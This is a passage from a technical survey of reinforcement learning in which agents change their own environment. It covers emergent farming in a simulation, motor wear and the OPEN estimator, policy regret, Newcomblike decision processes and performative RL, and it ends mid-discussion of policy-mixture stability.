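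Agents can move, carry water or seeds and drop them elsewhere, harvest plants, and protect the cells around them. Each agent sees the 11 by 11 cells around it, what it is carrying and the time of the season. Its policy is a transformer, a neural network that takes in a stretch of recent observations, actions and rewards. In the basic experiment, four agents trained for a million episodes. Each trained its own policy with PPO on only its own experience, so its environment kept changing as the others learned. Agents received rewards only for eating, and small penalties for actions.

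Hamon and colleagues recognised farming by four main measures: more crop plants, more watering, more weeding and less eating of wild plants. In the successful runs, the agents began as foragers, but after about 500,000 episodes they lived mostly on crops grown near the pond and moved around much less. They pulled weeds in summer and spread water and seeds in winter. When the researchers ran the same world with untrained agents or no agents, the crop only rose and fell with the seasons.

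Farming appeared only if wild food was scarce and the discount factor γ was high. With γ = 0.999, a reward one year away keeps 96 percent of its weight, compared with 1.5 percent with γ = 0.9. Agents with a low γ kept foraging even when there were hardly any wild plants. Agents with a high γ also kept foraging when wild food was plentiful, although farming could have earned them more.

In a further experiment, Hamon and colleagues made wild food plentiful, then scarce, then plentiful again during training. The agents took up farming during the shortage and kept it up afterwards. So with the same rules, rewards and amount of wild food, agents foraged or farmed depending on whether they had been through a shortage. The formalism can rank the two policies by return, but the learning algorithm didn't find the better one, farming, until a shortage made foraging less rewarding. This is probably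 because agents that are still learning to water plants get less reward than they would from picking what grows nearby.

This lock-in also differs from the kind biologists describe, because every episode starts with a fresh landscape and no agent inherits a field. Only the policy carries over from one episode to the next.

Farming did not take hold in groups of more than about five agents. Hamon and colleagues attribute this to cheaters, who ate the crop and left the work to others. Farming did succeed in larger groups once agents with high total rewards, whether farmers or cheaters, could reproduce by passing their policy to a new agent, while those with low totals died.

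The experiment is good evidence that RL can find a strategy of changing the environment for a delayed reward, without any bonus for the intermediate steps. The agents learned to sow in winter even though it brings no reward until the next summer at the earliest. But two features of this world make that strategy easier to discover than it would be elsewhere. First, farming rewards partial progress. One extra step of wet soil makes one plant slightly more valuable within the same summer, so an agent can improve gradually, whereas a half-built bridge would bring no reward. Second, the agents get a million episodes of 1,024 steps, which is about a billion steps or 25 million simulated years, and each reset gives them a new landscape to experiment on. An agent learning to farm on one real piece of land would not have that much time and could not start over.

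### Code that a later session reads

Coding agents change an environment they may have to work in again. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads a codebase, edits it and runs programs to check the result. A later session may begin with no memory of the earlier one except what the agent left in the files, such as a helper function, a test or a comment explaining why an obvious fix fails.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, call this niche construction and assert that Claude Code's edits open up new possibilities for its own later work. They give no measurements to support this, though they cite Anthropic's figures on the agent's use. It makes an average of 21 tool calls per task, and its longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures don't measure the state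 in which the agent leaves the code or how well it does when it comes back.

This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether such edits help or harm the agent's later work. A clear helper function could save the agent an hour in its next session, while a wrong comment could mislead it in every session in which it reads that comment. Martin and colleagues compared agents with and without a visible path, and a similar comparison could test the effect of edits. Researchers could give an agent the same new task in two codebases that behave identically, one containing the agent's earlier edits and the other written by someone else, and compare how often it succeeds and how much code it has to read.

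Whether a coding agent learns to write code that is easy to work with later may depend on how it was trained. If the agent is rewarded when the tests pass and the episode ends there, making the code easy to work with later adds nothing to the return. If it is trained on a long series of tasks in the same codebase, such code can increase the return by making later tasks easier.

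## When past actions change the rules the agent faces next

In most of the experiments so far, the agent's changes to its world disappeared when an episode ended. Outside a simulator, they often last. If a delivery robot drives hard on Monday, its motors are slightly worn on Tuesday, and the same command moves it more slowly. The robot caused this wear itself, but like the loosening hinge, the wear looks like a change in the rules unless the state records it.

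*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of work on agents that keep learning, sorts such changes by their cause. Under passive non-stationarity, the rules change for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, as when rush hour alters the traffic a taxi meets. Under active non-stationarity, the agent's past actions cause the change. Hybrid non-stationarity combines the two and is probably the most common case. For example, motors corrode with time and also wear with use, and a population's health depends both on new hospitals and on the treatments doctors gave in earlier years.

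Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, build this distinction into a formal model. Their agent meets a sequence of POMDPs, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, one per episode. All of them have the same states, actions and observations, but their transitions and rewards may differ. Episode i leaves a record H_i of what the agent observed, did and earned. The next POMDP depends on the last one and on that record:

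T(m, h, m′) = Pr(M_{i+1} = m′ | M_i = m, H_i = h)

If h makes no difference to T, the change is passive. Otherwise it is active or hybrid.

### A robot that wears out its motors

Chandak and colleagues give the example of a robot that does one task a day, either walking or running. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but running wears the motors, and each day of running lowers the later returns of both gaits by a small factor. Suppose the loss is 5 percent. A robot that runs every day earns 10, then 9.5, then 9.03, and after n days its total is

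10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / 0.05 = 200 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

A robot that walks every day has earned 8n by then.

| Days | Total from running | Total from walking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 80.3 | 80 |
| 11 | 86.2 | 88 |
| 100 | 198.8 | 800 |

Running is ahead for ten days and behind from the eleventh. However long the robot keeps running, its total never reaches 200.

If the modeller includes the wear in the state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with a clear answer. If the robot works forever, it should walk every day when the discount factor γ is above about 0.83 and run every day when γ is below that. If it retires on a known date and rewards are not discounted, it should walk until the last five days and then run, because the wear from running then affects few remaining days. Over 11 days this plan earns 93.2, more than walking every day or running every day.

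If a learner's designers assumed that the wear comes from outside, like rust, the learner may still track the decline accurately. After three days of running, it predicts that running will earn 8.57 the next day and walking 6.86. Running earns a quarter more than walking on any given day, however worn the motors are, so the robot runs again. Each choice would be correct if the motors wore down regardless of what the robot did. Because it runs every day, the robot never collects data from a day without wear, which is the only evidence that could correct the assumption.

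### One lifelong episode

A fair objection is that state augmentation already covers all this. If the state includes the condition of the motors, the episodes can be joined end to end into a single large POMDP with one lifelong episode. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that adding an unobserved time variable to the state turns any MDP with changing transitions and rewards into a stationary POMDP.

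Chandak and colleagues accept the equivalence but reply that methods for learning from one unending episode assume ergodicity, which real histories often lack. In public health, for example, no one can return a country to an earlier decade and try other treatments on the same population, and the population isn't settling into a steady pattern. Methods for evaluating a policy in the unending case also tend to require data from such a steady pattern and full knowledge of the state.

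So the single POMDP describes the problem correctly, but existing methods can't learn from it. Cutting the history into episodes leaves the past decades just as unreachable, but it is useful because it lets us make a further assumption about how one episode leads to the next.

### Assuming that the way things change is fixed

That assumption is higher-order stationarity: a policy's performance may change, but the way it changes does not. Write J_i(π) for the expected return of policy π in episode i, and π′ for the policy that the agent actually follows in that episode. Chandak and colleagues assume that, for every π and π′,

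Pr(J_{i+1}(π) | M_i; π′) = Pr(J_{i+1}(π) | J_i(π); π′)

We can then predict how well π would do tomorrow from how well it would do today and what the agent does today. For example, if running would earn 9.5 today, then tomorrow it would still earn 9.5 if the robot walks today, but 9.03 if the robot runs today. Sometimes one past value is not enough, because a return that rises and falls with the seasons passes through the same value on the way up and on the way down. Two values in a row show its direction. The assumption can be extended to any fixed number of past values.

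The OPEN algorithm uses the assumption to estimate how a new policy would perform over the next several episodes, from data that other policies produced. This requires answering two counterfactual questions. For example, the old policy might have run on 20 percent of days, while the new one would run on 80 percent.

The first is what the new policy would have earned on each past day. OPEN answers by reweighting the data. A day of running counts 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times, and a day of walking counts 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 times. With fresh motors the weighted average is

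0.2 × 4 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 8 = 9.6

which is exactly what the new policy would earn on average. In an episode with many actions, the weight is the product of such ratios over all of them.

This gives a series of estimates, one per day, and it is tempting to extend the trend. But the motors wore down at the old policy's pace, an average of 1 percent a day. OPEN therefore also asks what each day would have been like if the new policy had acted on the day before, and it multiplies each day's estimate by the weight of the previous day. In the example, this changes the expected performance on the next day, as a share of today's, from

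0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.99

to

0.2 × 4 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.96

Before anyone deploys the new policy, OPEN can predict that it would wear the motors by 4 percent a day. The old policy must have run the motors at least sometimes, though, because no weight can make up for missing data. If the two policies are the same, all the weights equal 1 and the existing trend continues, regardless of what caused the wear.

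OPEN then fits a regression that predicts each day's performance from that of earlier days, and uses it to forecast future performance. The reweighted estimates are very noisy, and noise in a regression's inputs pulls the estimated relationship towards zero, even with unlimited data. OPEN reduces this error by first predicting each input from still earlier performance, a technique called instrumental-variable regression.

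Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot simulation and three others: a car whose engine weakens more the faster it drives, air ambulances that slow down with use while the rate of urgent calls rises and falls, and a diabetes patient whose body changes regardless of treatment. In each, they collected 2,000 episodes under one policy and used them to predict another policy's returns over the next 200. In the robot's case, the old policy mostly walked and the new one mostly ran. OPEN correctly predicted that returns would fall faster after the switch than before.

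Where the agent's actions caused some of the change, OPEN's predictions were less biased than those of two other methods, one that ignores change and one that treats all change as passive. It even beat the passive method on the diabetes patient, apparently because that method is sensitive to its settings. When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely between trials. It also gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues warn that using it as it stands where safety is critical "would be irresponsible". OPEN evaluates a proposed policy but doesn't search for a better one.

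The assumption fails when damage builds up without affecting returns. A factory motor may wear down for months without slowing production and then break. Returns stay level until it breaks, so even a complete history of them gives no warning. A sensor that measured the wear would provide that warning.

### Policy regret

OPEN relies on an assumption about how the world responds to the agent. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) asked what a learner can guarantee when it knows very little about that response. In each round t of a T-round bandit problem, the learner picks an action x_t, suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and sees only the value of that loss. The loss is written f_t(x₁, …, x_t) because it may depend on all the learner's actions so far.

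Theorists judge such a learner by its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of some alternative, usually one action y repeated in every round. The ordinary definition is

Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, x_t) − Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y)

Here the environment responds to what the learner really did, and y replaces only the latest action. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead:

Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y)

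Now the environment responds to the alternative as well. If losses depend only on the current action, the two definitions agree.

The two measures of regret give very different results for the robot, which earned a total reward of 198.8 over 100 days. Walking on those same days, with the motors just as worn, would have earned 159, so the robot has no regret by the ordinary measure. But if it had walked from the start, it would have earned 800, so its policy regret is about 601.

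A learner can even improve its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look worse. Suppose that after a certain action, every action in the next round incurs the maximum loss of 1. A learner that keeps taking this action then loses 1 in every round, but its ordinary regret stops growing because any other action would have incurred the same loss in that round.

Policy regret fixes the definition, but no learner can keep it low in every environment. Suppose a learner chooses between left and right, and the first round carries no loss. In one environment, starting with left makes both actions incur a loss of 1 in every later round, while starting with right makes both incur a loss of 0. In a second environment, these effects are swapped. Any learner has at least a one-half chance of starting with the action that leads to losses in at least one of the two environments. Over 1,000 rounds, its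 expected loss there is at least about 500 higher than if it had always played the other action. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because both actions have the same loss in each round.

Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner there is an environment with unlimited memory in which policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round never shrinks. An MDP with three states describes the environment in the example, and a best policy exists, but the learner makes the only choice that matters before it has any data.

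### Environments with limited memory

Guarantees become possible if the effects of past actions wear off. Suppose each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues then take any ordinary bandit algorithm and slow it down. The learner plays each chosen action τ times in a row, and the algorithm receives the average loss as if it came from a single round. Only the first m rounds of each batch still show the effects of the previous one. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the slowed version is at most

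τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches shrink the middle term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. EXP3 is a standard algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √J. With the best batch length, which grows like T^{1/3}, its policy regret grows like T^{2/3}. With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, each batch lasts 47 rounds, and the main term of the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round.

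Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) showed in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no cleverer method can do much better, a question Arora and colleagues had left open. They used a very simple kind of one-round memory, in which the learner loses an extra 1 whenever it changes its action, much as a factory pays to refit a production line. In their hardest case, the losses of all actions drift up and down together, with one action always slightly better. A learner that stays with one action sees the drift but not the difference, so it has to keep switching to find the better action. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gives the arithmetic for two actions. Finding the better one over T rounds takes on the order of T^{2/3} switches, each of which adds 1 to the loss. A learner that makes far fewer switches loses about an extra T^{−1/3} per round, which also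 adds up to about T^{2/3}.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that, for a fixed number of actions, the best achievable regret grows at exactly the rate (T / log T)^{2/3}. Simply repeating actions in blocks therefore leads to slightly more regret than necessary. Gan's algorithm switches at random moments inside each block and gives the most weight to losses just before and just after a switch, when drift has had little time to obscure the difference between the two actions.

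None of these bounds covers the robot, because its motors carry the effects of every day it has run. If a mechanic replaced the motors every 30 days, m would be at most 29 and the guarantee would apply. Arora and colleagues compare limited memory with a condition in earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that an agent can eventually learn in environments that allow quick recovery from mistakes.

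Limited memory is not always enough when each round is a task with many steps. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study a learner whose opponent responds to its recent policies. Even if the opponent's way of responding never changes, the learner may have to try a large share of all its policies. A learner with 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps per episode has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. If the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, policy regret can grow as slowly as √T, because trying one policy gives information about many others.

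### Agents that never stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that deployed agents should keep learning as long as they still receive a reward signal and their world is too complex for them to master. One of their four reasons is that agents cause changes themselves. The others are outside changes, new goals and situations that training never covered.

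Behdin and colleagues' main example of self-caused change is how the ride-hailing company Lyft matches drivers with passengers. Each match moves the driver and so affects which matches are possible next. In 2021 Lyft deployed an algorithm that kept learning from the outcomes of its matches and brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. Much of the change that matches cause is only a change of state, like a move in chess, but they count it as non-stationarity because they treat each new history as the start of a new environment.

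Continual learning also doesn't make an agent account for its own effects. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool whose developers updated its policy every 1.5 to 2 hours using programmers' reactions to its suggestions. The tool made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. But its objective counts only the immediate reward from each suggestion. A robot trained on such an objective would still run every day, even though it would detect every drop in its returns.

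What an agent learns stays useful for longer when its environment changes more slowly. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that when other learners cause the change, reusable patterns of behaviour can last for a time inversely proportional to those learners' learning rate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes the literature on continual RL as "relatively nascent" and expresses doubt that one algorithm will do well in all environments, a doubt that the two-action example supports.

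Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different way to evaluate such agents. They replace the MDP with a history-based environment and give up the search for an optimal policy. Since no one can replay a history, they compare the agent with alternatives starting from the situations it actually reached. Their measure, deviation regret, is the average across steps of how much more the agent would have earned over a set period if it had switched to another policy at that step. It includes the environment's response to the other policy within each period, but not the effects of having followed that policy earlier.

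A practical advantage of deviation regret is that an agent that acts with enough randomness can estimate it from its own data, using the same kind of reweighting as OPEN. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argued that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts. Bowling and Elelimy answer that regret of this kind has a clear meaning, because it measures how much the agent would prefer to have acted differently in the situations it was in.

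Deviation regret leaves out the damage the robot has already done to its motors. Over an undiscounted period of 100 days, a robot that always runs would gain 601 points by switching to walking on the first day. After 100 days of running, its motors give 0.6 percent of their original returns, and the same switch would gain only 3.6 points over the next 100 days. The average gain over all days tends to zero, so in the long run a robot that has ruined its motors has no more deviation regret than one that walked every day. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that their measure cannot rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. Policy regret can rank the two robots, and it puts the one that walked far ahead.

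## When the environment responds to the policy as a whole

A robot's motors wear out because of the actions it has taken, however likely those actions were. People can also respond to what they expect an agent to do, before it has done anything.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose its developers compare careful and aggressive driving by having the car pick one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it picked, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving presumably wins, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little travel time. The company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer than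 on the careful days of the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The paper cites reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars on real roads.

The experiment correctly measured the results of careful driving when other drivers expect a mixture of styles, but the company needed to know the results when other drivers expect careful driving every time.

A history-based environment covers part of this. If drivers learned only from meeting one car, that car's history would contain everything they respond to. But they also meet other cars with the same software and read about them in the news, and none of this appears in the first car's history. In the extreme case, someone could read the car's code and respond to a policy that has never chosen an action.

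### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues model such cases with a Newcomblike decision process (NDP). It has the same parts as an MDP, but its transitions T(s, a, π) and rewards R(s, a, s′, π) depend on the policy π as well as the state and action. Two agents can take the same action in the same state and get different results because one was more likely to take it.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, someone who is good at predicting the player puts the million in the opaque box only if they expect the player to take that box alone. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains, but players who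 take only the opaque box usually leave richer.

In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the player's policy but not how the random draw will come out. Let p be the probability that the player takes one box. The average rewards are then:

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 5 + 10p

For every p, taking both boxes pays 5 more. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

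which rises with p. A player who always takes one box earns 10, and a player who always takes both earns 5. The first comparison changes the action while the policy stays the same, and the second changes the policy and therefore what is in the box. In an MDP this conflict cannot arise, because a new policy leaves the rewards and transitions for each action as they were.

The puzzle doesn't need an NDP if the predictor guesses the action itself with fixed accuracy and the player can't randomise unpredictably. An ordinary MDP is then enough, and taking one box has the higher expected reward. Bell and colleagues think their version fits AI better, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly, while someone who has its source code can work out the probabilities it uses.

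A modeller can also recover an ordinary problem by treating the choice of policy as the action. Newcomb's problem then becomes a bandit problem whose options are all the values of p from 0 to 1, each with a fixed average reward of 5 + 5p. So the formalism can express an environment that responds to the policy, but the agent may have to try a huge number of policies, as it does against an adaptive opponent, and follow each long enough to see how others respond. Q-learning avoids this search by judging each action separately, but judging actions separately is what goes wrong in an NDP.

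### Policies that a learner can settle on

Suppose a Q-learning agent faces Newcomb's problem many times, starting with p = 0.9. Taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 14, so the agent starts taking both more often. As p falls, both averages fall, but taking both boxes still pays 5 more, so the agent keeps shifting toward it until p is close to 0. Each change looks like an improvement, but the agent's average reward drops from 9.5 to about 5.

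The agent ends up there because taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, when the agent follows it, every action the agent takes is among the best available. The idea comes from philosophical decision theory. Ratificationism is, very roughly, the view that a decision is rational only if the chosen act still looks best after the decision is made. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this.

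Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a value-based agent can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. In the long run the agent must take the actions with the highest estimated values, and if its policy converges, its estimates must become accurate for that policy. If the agent converged to a policy that sometimes takes an inferior action, that action's estimated value would eventually be lower than a better action's, and the agent would stop taking it. This contradicts the assumption that the policy had converged.

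The second condition requires the agent to keep exploring. Without it, the theorem guarantees only that all the actions the final policy takes are equally good. An agent that always takes one box meets this weaker condition because it takes only one action, and it could keep doing so because it never finds out what both boxes pay. But even the weaker condition excludes some optimal policies. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the environment heavily penalises any policy far from an even split between two actions. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 percent of the time, although the reward for that action is always 1 higher than for the other.

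### Learners that never settle

If the environment's response varies continuously with the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists. A learner may still never reach it.

In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death knows the man's policy and chooses between the cities with the same probabilities. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If the man stays with probability q, staying earns 10(1 − q) on average and fleeing earns 10q, so the policy earns 20q(1 − q). That is 0 if he always makes the same choice and 5 if he tosses a fair coin. The coin toss is optimal and is the only strongly ratifiable policy. This NDP therefore has no optimal policy that doesn't randomise, although every MDP has one.

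An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with a small probability ε it tries something else. It never mixes two actions evenly, so here it cannot converge to any policy. It stays in Damascus until its estimate for Damascus falls far enough, then moves to Aleppo, but Death moves there too. As ε shrinks, the agent's average reward approaches 0.

Softmax agents do better, because they choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 and the best policy is to flee two times out of three. The agents reliably found this policy as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

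Bell and colleagues built the Repellor Problem to make softmax agents fail, and they prove that even if such an agent cools slowly, its policy almost surely never converges. The problem has three actions arranged in a ring, and the only strongly ratifiable policy takes each a third of the time. Close to that policy, an action's reward rises steeply with its own probability, so when one action becomes slightly more common by chance, the agent starts to favour it and moves away from the even mixture. Further out, each action's reward equals the probability of the next action in the ring, so whichever action the agent favours makes a different one look better.

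Simpler problems may have the same effect. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does, and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In five runs, an ε-greedy agent kept switching moves and stayed with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the agent never settles, but have not proved it.

These examples are meant to isolate the effect. Most of a car's surroundings respond only to its actions, and when only part of the environment responds to the policy as a whole, ordinary value-based learning may often work well enough.

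### Stable and optimal policies

A separate line of research reached the same problem from supervised learning, beginning with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020). The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is performative because saying it is the apology. A prediction is performative if making it changes what it predicts, as when a congestion forecast leads a network operator to reroute traffic.

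Some institutions want this effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. If the help works and a pupil graduates, a measure of accuracy alone counts that success as a prediction error, so the objective must also include the value of graduating.

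*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. When an agent deploys policy π, the environment becomes an MDP written M(π), with its own transitions and rewards. Let V(π′, π) be the return from following policy π′ in M(π). This gives two different goals:

- π is performatively stable if no other π′ has a higher V(π′, π).
- π is performatively optimal if no other π′ has a higher V(π′, π′) than V(π, π).

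A policy is stable if it is the best one for the environment that its own deployment produces. A policy is optimal if it earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment it would produce. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable and taking one is optimal. More generally, a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state is stable, because in a fixed MDP a policy is the best one if changing its action in any single state would not improve it.

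The paper illustrates the difference with one state and two actions. Let θ be the probability of action a, and let e be a small positive number below 1/4. Action a pays 1/2 − eθ and action b pays 1/2 + eθ. Whenever θ is above 0, b pays more, so a learner that treats the rewards as fixed moves towards b. At θ = 0 both actions pay 1/2 and the learner has no reason to move, so always taking b is stable. But the average reward is

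θ(1/2 − eθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + eθ) = 1/2 + eθ(1 − 2θ)

which is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + e/8. With e = 0.2, the optimal policy earns 0.525 per step. It takes action a, which pays 0.45, a quarter of the time, because this raises what b pays to 0.55.

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that researchers have mostly looked for stable solutions because they can check that a policy is stable by knowing only the environment it produces. Checking that it is optimal also requires knowing how every other policy would do in an environment that may not have been observed yet.

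### Repeated retraining

A company that notices its environment changing will probably retrain its policy. It collects new data under the deployed policy, finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys that, and repeats. If retraining stops changing the policy, the policy is stable.

In Death in Damascus, the process never stops. While Death waits in Damascus, the best policy is to flee to Aleppo. Once the man always flees, Death waits in Aleppo instead, so the best policy is to stay in Damascus.

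*Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that retraining converges to a stable solution under two conditions. First, when the agent changes how often it visits each state and takes each action there, the rewards and transition probabilities must change at most in proportion. Second, the training objective must include a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions, and the penalty must be strong enough relative to how strongly the environment responds. The distance to the stable solution then shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. This solution is stable for the objective with the penalty, but only approximately stable for the rewards alone.

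Death in Damascus shows how the penalty works. Subtract (λ/2)(q² + (1 − q)²) from the man's average reward, which makes one-sided policies costly. The best new policy q′ then satisfies

q′ − 1/2 = −(10/λ)(q − 1/2)

as long as q′ stays between 0 and 1. With λ = 20, each round halves the distance from the fair coin: from q = 0.9, the man moves to 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.45. With λ = 5, each round doubles the distance until he is again switching between always staying and always fleeing.

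The general theorem requires a far larger penalty. For 10 states, γ = 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.001, its formula requires λ to be above about 197,000. With rewards of at most 1, the total return cannot exceed 10, so reward would have almost no influence on the agent's policy under such a penalty.

Much smaller penalties worked in the paper's experiments, where an agent steers a figure across a small grid towards a goal and other agents can vote to override its moves, depending on its policy. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the voters' behaviour changed smoothly with the policy, but did not converge when they responded too sharply. When the agent had to estimate the new environment from a limited number of runs, it only got near the stable solution, and more runs brought it closer. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic,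 2025) extends the guarantee to linear MDPs, a standard theoretical model for problems with too many states to list.

### Responses that take time

So far the environment has responded to each new policy at once, but real drivers take time to notice that a car has become more careful. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes the next environment depend on both the current one and the policy. If the agent keeps the same policy, the environment eventually settles down.

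Suppose that each month, drivers close half of the remaining gap between their current habits and their eventual response to new software. A company that retrains every month then learns from drivers who have only half adjusted to its latest version. If it waits four months and trains on only the last month's data, drivers are 94 percent adjusted, but three months of data go unused. Rank and colleagues' algorithm also keeps a policy in place for several rounds before retraining, but it combines data from those rounds, so it needs less from each one. In their simulations, it converged significantly faster than retraining every round or using only the last round's data.

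A gradual response can also make state augmentation possible again. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) describe a bank whose approval rate gradually shifts the average credit score of later applicants, and they treat this as an environment that depends on the policy. But with many applicants, the approval rate is visible in the loans the bank has granted, so a modeller could include the average score in the state and use an ordinary MDP. The same would work for the cars if other drivers responded only to driving they had seen and the modeller could measure their habits across the whole fleet.

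Outside causes complicate retraining further, though they can also help it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies supervised learning in which a share α of the data comes from a source that the model cannot influence. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)k, where k measures how strongly the rest of the data responds to the model. With k = 1.5 and no outside share, convergence is not guaranteed. With α = 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so retraining converges to the stable model. But if the outside source keeps changing, the stable model also moves, and the guarantee weakens as the total distance it moves increases.

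### Finding the optimal policy

Retraining more often or more patiently still leads at best to a stable policy. The player in Newcomb's problem would keep taking both boxes. To find an optimal policy, the learner has to account for the environment's response.

Choosing a policy is straightforward if the agent already knows how the environment will respond to it. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that picks, from a list of candidate policies, the one with the highest guaranteed value. They gave it a Newcomb problem with $10 or nothing in the opaque box, $1 in the other, and a predictor of known accuracy. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the accuracy was above 0.55, which is the correct threshold. At that accuracy, taking only the opaque box instead of both raises the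 chance of finding the $10 by 10 percentage points, which is worth $1 and offsets the $1 given up.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to make decisions when the agent cannot assign probabilities. It contributes little to the result of this test, because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and has nothing to learn. The agent takes one box because it scores policies instead of actions, and a simpler agent that scored policies would do the same.

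*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives a method for an agent that doesn't know how the environment responds to its policy. The agent deploys pairs of policies that differ slightly from its current one in opposite directions, measures the return of each in the environment that results from it, and moves towards the better one. In Newcomb's problem, a player with p = 0.5 would try p = 0.51 and p = 0.49. The returns are 7.55 and 7.45, so the player raises p. A Q-learning agent at p = 0.5 instead compares the two actions, finds that they yield 5 and 10, and lowers p.

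Their algorithm is the first with a proof that it reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the accuracy required. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to the policy and that a bonus for randomness outweighs this response, and "optimal" refers to the return including that bonus. The number of policies the algorithm must evaluate grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation takes some computing time in a simulation, but on real roads it would require changing the cars' software and waiting for other drivers to adjust.

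Basu and colleagues instead extend the policy-gradient method. Ordinary policy gradients ask how the return changes if the agent shifts towards better actions while the environment stays the same. Their formula adds two terms, one for how the new policy changes the rewards and one for how it changes the transitions. In Newcomb's problem the ordinary term is

10p − (5 + 10p) = −5

because one box pays 5 less. But raising p also raises the reward of both actions at a rate of 10, so the full gradient is −5 + 10 = 5 and the player should raise p. The agent needs a model of how rewards and transitions depend on its policy to compute the extra terms, and a wrong model could point it the wrong way.

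In simulations, this algorithm earned higher average returns than two retraining algorithms, including Rank and colleagues'. But for the main class of problems they analyse, Basu and colleagues prove convergence only to within about 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum. With γ = 0.9, this margin is about 10, equal to the total discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step.

### The survival chain

All these guarantees assume that the environment responds smoothly, but people often respond abruptly. A driver may pull out in front of a car when sure it will stop, but wait when slightly less sure. In performative prediction, researchers showed in 2026 that a learner can reach stability on average by deploying a random mixture of models, however abruptly the data respond. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks whether mixtures of policies can do the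 same for RL. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy.

The answer depends on the definition of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability also compares the mixture with alternative policies, but it weights each change of action by how often the current policies visit the state where the change is made. It does not account for the different states that the agent would reach as a result of these changes.

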